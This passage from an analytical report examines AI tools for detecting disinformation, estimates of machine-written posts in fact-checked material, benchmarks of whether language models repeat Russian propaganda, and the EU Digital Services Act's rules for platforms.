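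Neither method shows which of the 678 flags are wrong. Anyone who wants to act against a particular article still has to read it.

### Tools that journalists can use

The EU has funded several projects to give journalists detection tools. One of them, vera.ai, ran from 2022 to 2025. Its main product is the Fake News Debunker, a free browser extension with around 20 tools. Among the established ones, Media and Learning's *vera.ai* lists reverse image search across seven search engines and a tool that breaks a video into stills. These help journalists trace images but don't assess whether an article misleads. The extension also has tools for text, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *And that's a wrap! Conclusion of the veraAI project* (2025), and some of the project's tools are available on Truly Media, a verification platform.

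Users had a say in the tools' design. DW Innovation, a team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes workshops and evaluation sessions with more than 50 people from journalism, design and academia, meant to fit the tools to existing newsroom practices. CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools*, a summary in the EU's research database, stresses that the tools need human oversight to be usable. The project's report on its final releases, by Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, also covers difficulties in real-world deployment. User sessions can show whether journalists understand a warning, but measuring how many of a day's warnings are correct requires checking them on news that nobody has selected beforehand.

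PROMPT, a smaller pilot on disinformation narratives, ran from September 2024 to February 2026 with a budget of about €1.4 million, according to *Predictive Research on Misinformation and narratives Propagation Trajectories (PROMPT)*, a page by its Latvian partner, Rīga Stradiņš University (RSU). It covered the war in Ukraine, LGBTQIA+ rights and the 2024 European elections. The team told the European Journalism Observatory that it was sceptical of "silver-bullet" models and wanted to make a useful one (*New pilot-project PROMPT seeks to identify and analyse the emergence of disinformation*, 2025). The French company Opsci.ai led the work on three tools, including a "sensitivity meter" for Wikipedia, according to RSU.

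PROMPT used zero-shot prompting to describe posts, not to judge whether they were true. The European Journalism Observatory's *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* gives the example of a post that says, "The vaccine was rushed. No one knows what's really in it." The model might record health authorities as the target, experimental vaccines as the narrative, and distrust and fear as the emotions. Labels like these can be very useful to an analyst sorting thousands of posts, but they don't show whether a post came from a worried parent or a paid propagandist. The project also assigned posts to narratives it had already identified, so a new narrative could easily be misclassified as an old one.

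Neither project seems to have published a count of how often its text labels proved correct when fact-checkers used them on incoming news. A third project, FIMI-RESIST, might do so. Its CORDIS grant record describes the uptake of earlier EU-funded tools as "fragmented" and their usability as "often limited", so the project will test existing tools instead of building more. *EU backs €3.5 million project to test disinformation tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the University of Mainz leads the project, which began on 1 September 2026 and will run until the end of February 2029. It will compare 20 tools on shared benchmarks, and journalists, fact-checkers, security specialists and civil society groups will help judge whether the tools suit their work.

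The project has no results yet. Its partners include Deutsche Welle, which helped evaluate vera.ai's tools, and technology companies such as Factiverse, so readers will want to know whether any partner evaluated its own product. The most useful results would be the number of warnings each tool raises on an ordinary day and the share that a fact-checker confirms.

### Disinformation written by language models

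Language models may have written or edited 1.85% of the social media posts that fact-checkers dealt with in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, up from 0.93% in 2021. Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) estimated these shares in *Beyond speculation* by running two detectors of machine-written text over MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of posts matched to fact-checked claims. They counted a post as machine-written only if one detector was certain and the other didn't rule it out.

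They conclude that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were written or modified by a language model, because at least 93% of the detectors' positive verdicts were right on collections with known authorship. The rare-case problem applies here too, because at least half of the texts in those collections were machine-written, compared with only a few in a hundred of the posts. The precision measured on the collections therefore doesn't carry over to the posts.

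The correction formula gives a fairer estimate. On the one benchmark made up of social media posts, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.1% of the human texts and caught about half of the machine-written ones. Correcting for those rates lowers the 2023 figure from 1.85% to about 1.6% and the 2021 figure to about zero. So 1.85% is a reasonable best guess but not a safe minimum. On a benchmark of student essays and news, the detectors wrongly flagged 5.8% of human texts, and a rate that high would account for the whole 1.85%. The increase between 2021 and 2023 is more certain than either year's level, because the detectors' false alarms were probably about as common in both years.

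The differences between languages are harder to trust. Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%) had the highest shares. But Macko and colleagues ignored one detector's high-confidence results in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian because it flagged too much human writing, which partly explains the lower figures for those four languages. The study also doesn't show that people who post false claims use language models more than others do. Among posts rated false, 1.36% looked machine-written, compared with 0.76% of posts rated true, but the 0.76% amounts to only six posts.

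These measurements stop in 2024. In a sample of posts on X about that year's US election, the share rose from 0.44% to 2.39% by November. Language models have since become much better and more widely used, so today's share is probably higher. Text from better models may be harder for such detectors to recognise.

It is unclear whether disinformation detectors treat machine-written text differently, and the indirect evidence is mixed. A classifier trained on *PolyTruth*, whose true statements are machine-written, could learn to take machine prose as a sign of truth, while one trained on fake news written by a language model might learn the opposite. A direct test would be to have a model reword human-written articles without changing their claims, then compare the detector's verdicts on the two versions. Disinformation operators may also adapt their texts to evade detection, which is one reason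 Tonneau and colleagues release SWARM only to researchers who apply for it.

### Can propaganda sway the model that does the judging?

A language model learns from web text, which includes propaganda, so it might accept the narratives it is supposed to spot. In 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models for this. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes the benchmark, which has 75 questions in three languages about 14 propaganda narratives. Some questions are worded neutrally, and others are biased or manipulative. Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5, where 1 means the model repeated Russian talking points. The models couldn't search the web.

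Anthropic's models did best, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. Models from the French company Mistral finished in the bottom third, and all four that the institute tested were likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers, according to Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026).

Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the answers and may favour those that resemble its own. Experts at Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, validated the judge. A study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also found a high rate of misinformation in Mistral's answers, about 37%. This supports the bottom of the ranking but is little evidence about the top. The institute publishes the scores on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, and could check for this bias by having a judge from a different company rescore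 the same answers.

Even a fair ranking wouldn't show which model makes the best detector. The benchmark measures how a model answers questions about Ukraine or NATO, whereas a detector has to identify what someone else's article claims. A model that rebuts every Russian claim would get top marks in the Estonian test, but it might also flag a journalist's report on the rally in Harnfeld because the report contains the candidate's claims. Conversely, a model that scores poorly in the test can be good at detection work. A 2024 version of Mistral Large was the best of seven open models at matching posts to earlier fact-checks.

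Results differ when models can search the web. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates news sites, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. GDI chose the subjects for their lack of other coverage, so these rates are far higher than typical questions would produce. The two companies' models scored almost the same here, despite the large gap between them in the Estonian benchmark. Good training may not help a model much when the only pages on a subject come from propagandists.

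The language of a question also affects which sources AI applications cite. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence asked four applications 54 questions about Latvia's October 2026 election and collected 18,263 answers. According to Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), 34.6% of the answers in Russian cited at least one source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8% in English and 4% in Latvian. Gemini cited such sources in 57.5% of its Russian answers and OpenAI's search service in 16.8%, so the results depend on the companies' choices as well as on what is on the web.

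The answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate, and citing a source doesn't make an answer false. But a detector may use the same kind of search to collect its evidence, so it could check a Sputnik story against a statement by the Russian foreign ministry and find that they agree.

GDI suggests a regularly updated list of excluded sites. This would block openly state-run sources, which made up far more of the hostile references in the Latvian study than the Pravda network did (1%). But the applications most often cited bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives, and a list of sites attributed to foreign states might well omit it. Searching in a second language as well would be an easy safeguard to add.

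### Lawful opinion and what EU law asks of platforms

The argument for automatic flagging is that people can't keep up with the volume of news. A model can go through 10,000 articles in minutes, including articles in languages nobody on the staff reads, and the articles it flags will include about ten times as many relevant ones as a random sample of the same size. Without automatic flagging, many false stories will have finished spreading before a fact-checker notices them.

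The argument against it is partly about errors. The 540 false alarms in the example would fall disproportionately on journalists who cover the same subjects as the propagandists, and perhaps on right-leaning outlets, as in the American tests by Verhoeven and colleagues. Three mistaken entries in EUvsDisinfo, all made by people, led to a lawsuit in the Netherlands.

The harder objection is that even a detector with no errors would correctly flag the *taz* commentary on sanctions, so better models won't remove the problem. The commentary is a lawful opinion in a respectable newspaper.

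How much either objection matters depends on what happens after an article is flagged. If the flag only sends the article to a person to read, a false alarm takes two minutes of their time. If a platform hides every flagged article, and 2% of articles support a narrative, it will hide four articles that support no narrative for each one that does, and some of those wrongly hidden will be honest opinion. The evidence in the earlier sections is strong enough to justify sending flagged articles to a reader, but far too weak to justify hiding them all.

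EU law doesn't require platforms to hide such articles. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, adopted in 2022, leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal content. Much disinformation is lawful, and so are most opinions that match a propaganda narrative. Platforms must let people report illegal content and process the reports. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post, so no platform has to run a detector over everything.

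The Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to public debate, elections and freedom of expression, and take measures to reduce them. The same article therefore covers both a platform whose detector suppresses honest reporting and one that lets a disinformation campaign run.

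Platforms may still restrict lawful posts under their own terms of service. When they do, the Act requires them to give the user reasons, including whether software made the decision, and to let the user complain. They can't let software alone decide the complaint.

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation adds commitments for the companies that sign it, such as cutting off advertising money for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. The Commission brought this industry code into the framework of the Act in 2025, but signing is still voluntary. The code doesn't commit anyone to deleting a post merely because it is false. Following it can help a very large platform show that it is reducing its risks.

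Regulators can also act without judging individual articles. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that in its preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026, the Commission targeted the design of the recommender system as well as the content. The same newsletter reports that during Brazil's presidential runoff, the electoral court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' content without justification. Meta blamed technical failures and denied political bias. Outsiders will find it hard to tell technical failures from political bias without knowing how often Meta's systems make mistakes and whose posts they affect.

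The Act requires platforms to publish some of that information. Their moderation reports must include indicators of how accurate their automated systems are and how often they may be wrong. For lawful news and opinion, the useful figure would be the share of flags that were correct on articles people actually posted, reported separately for each language.
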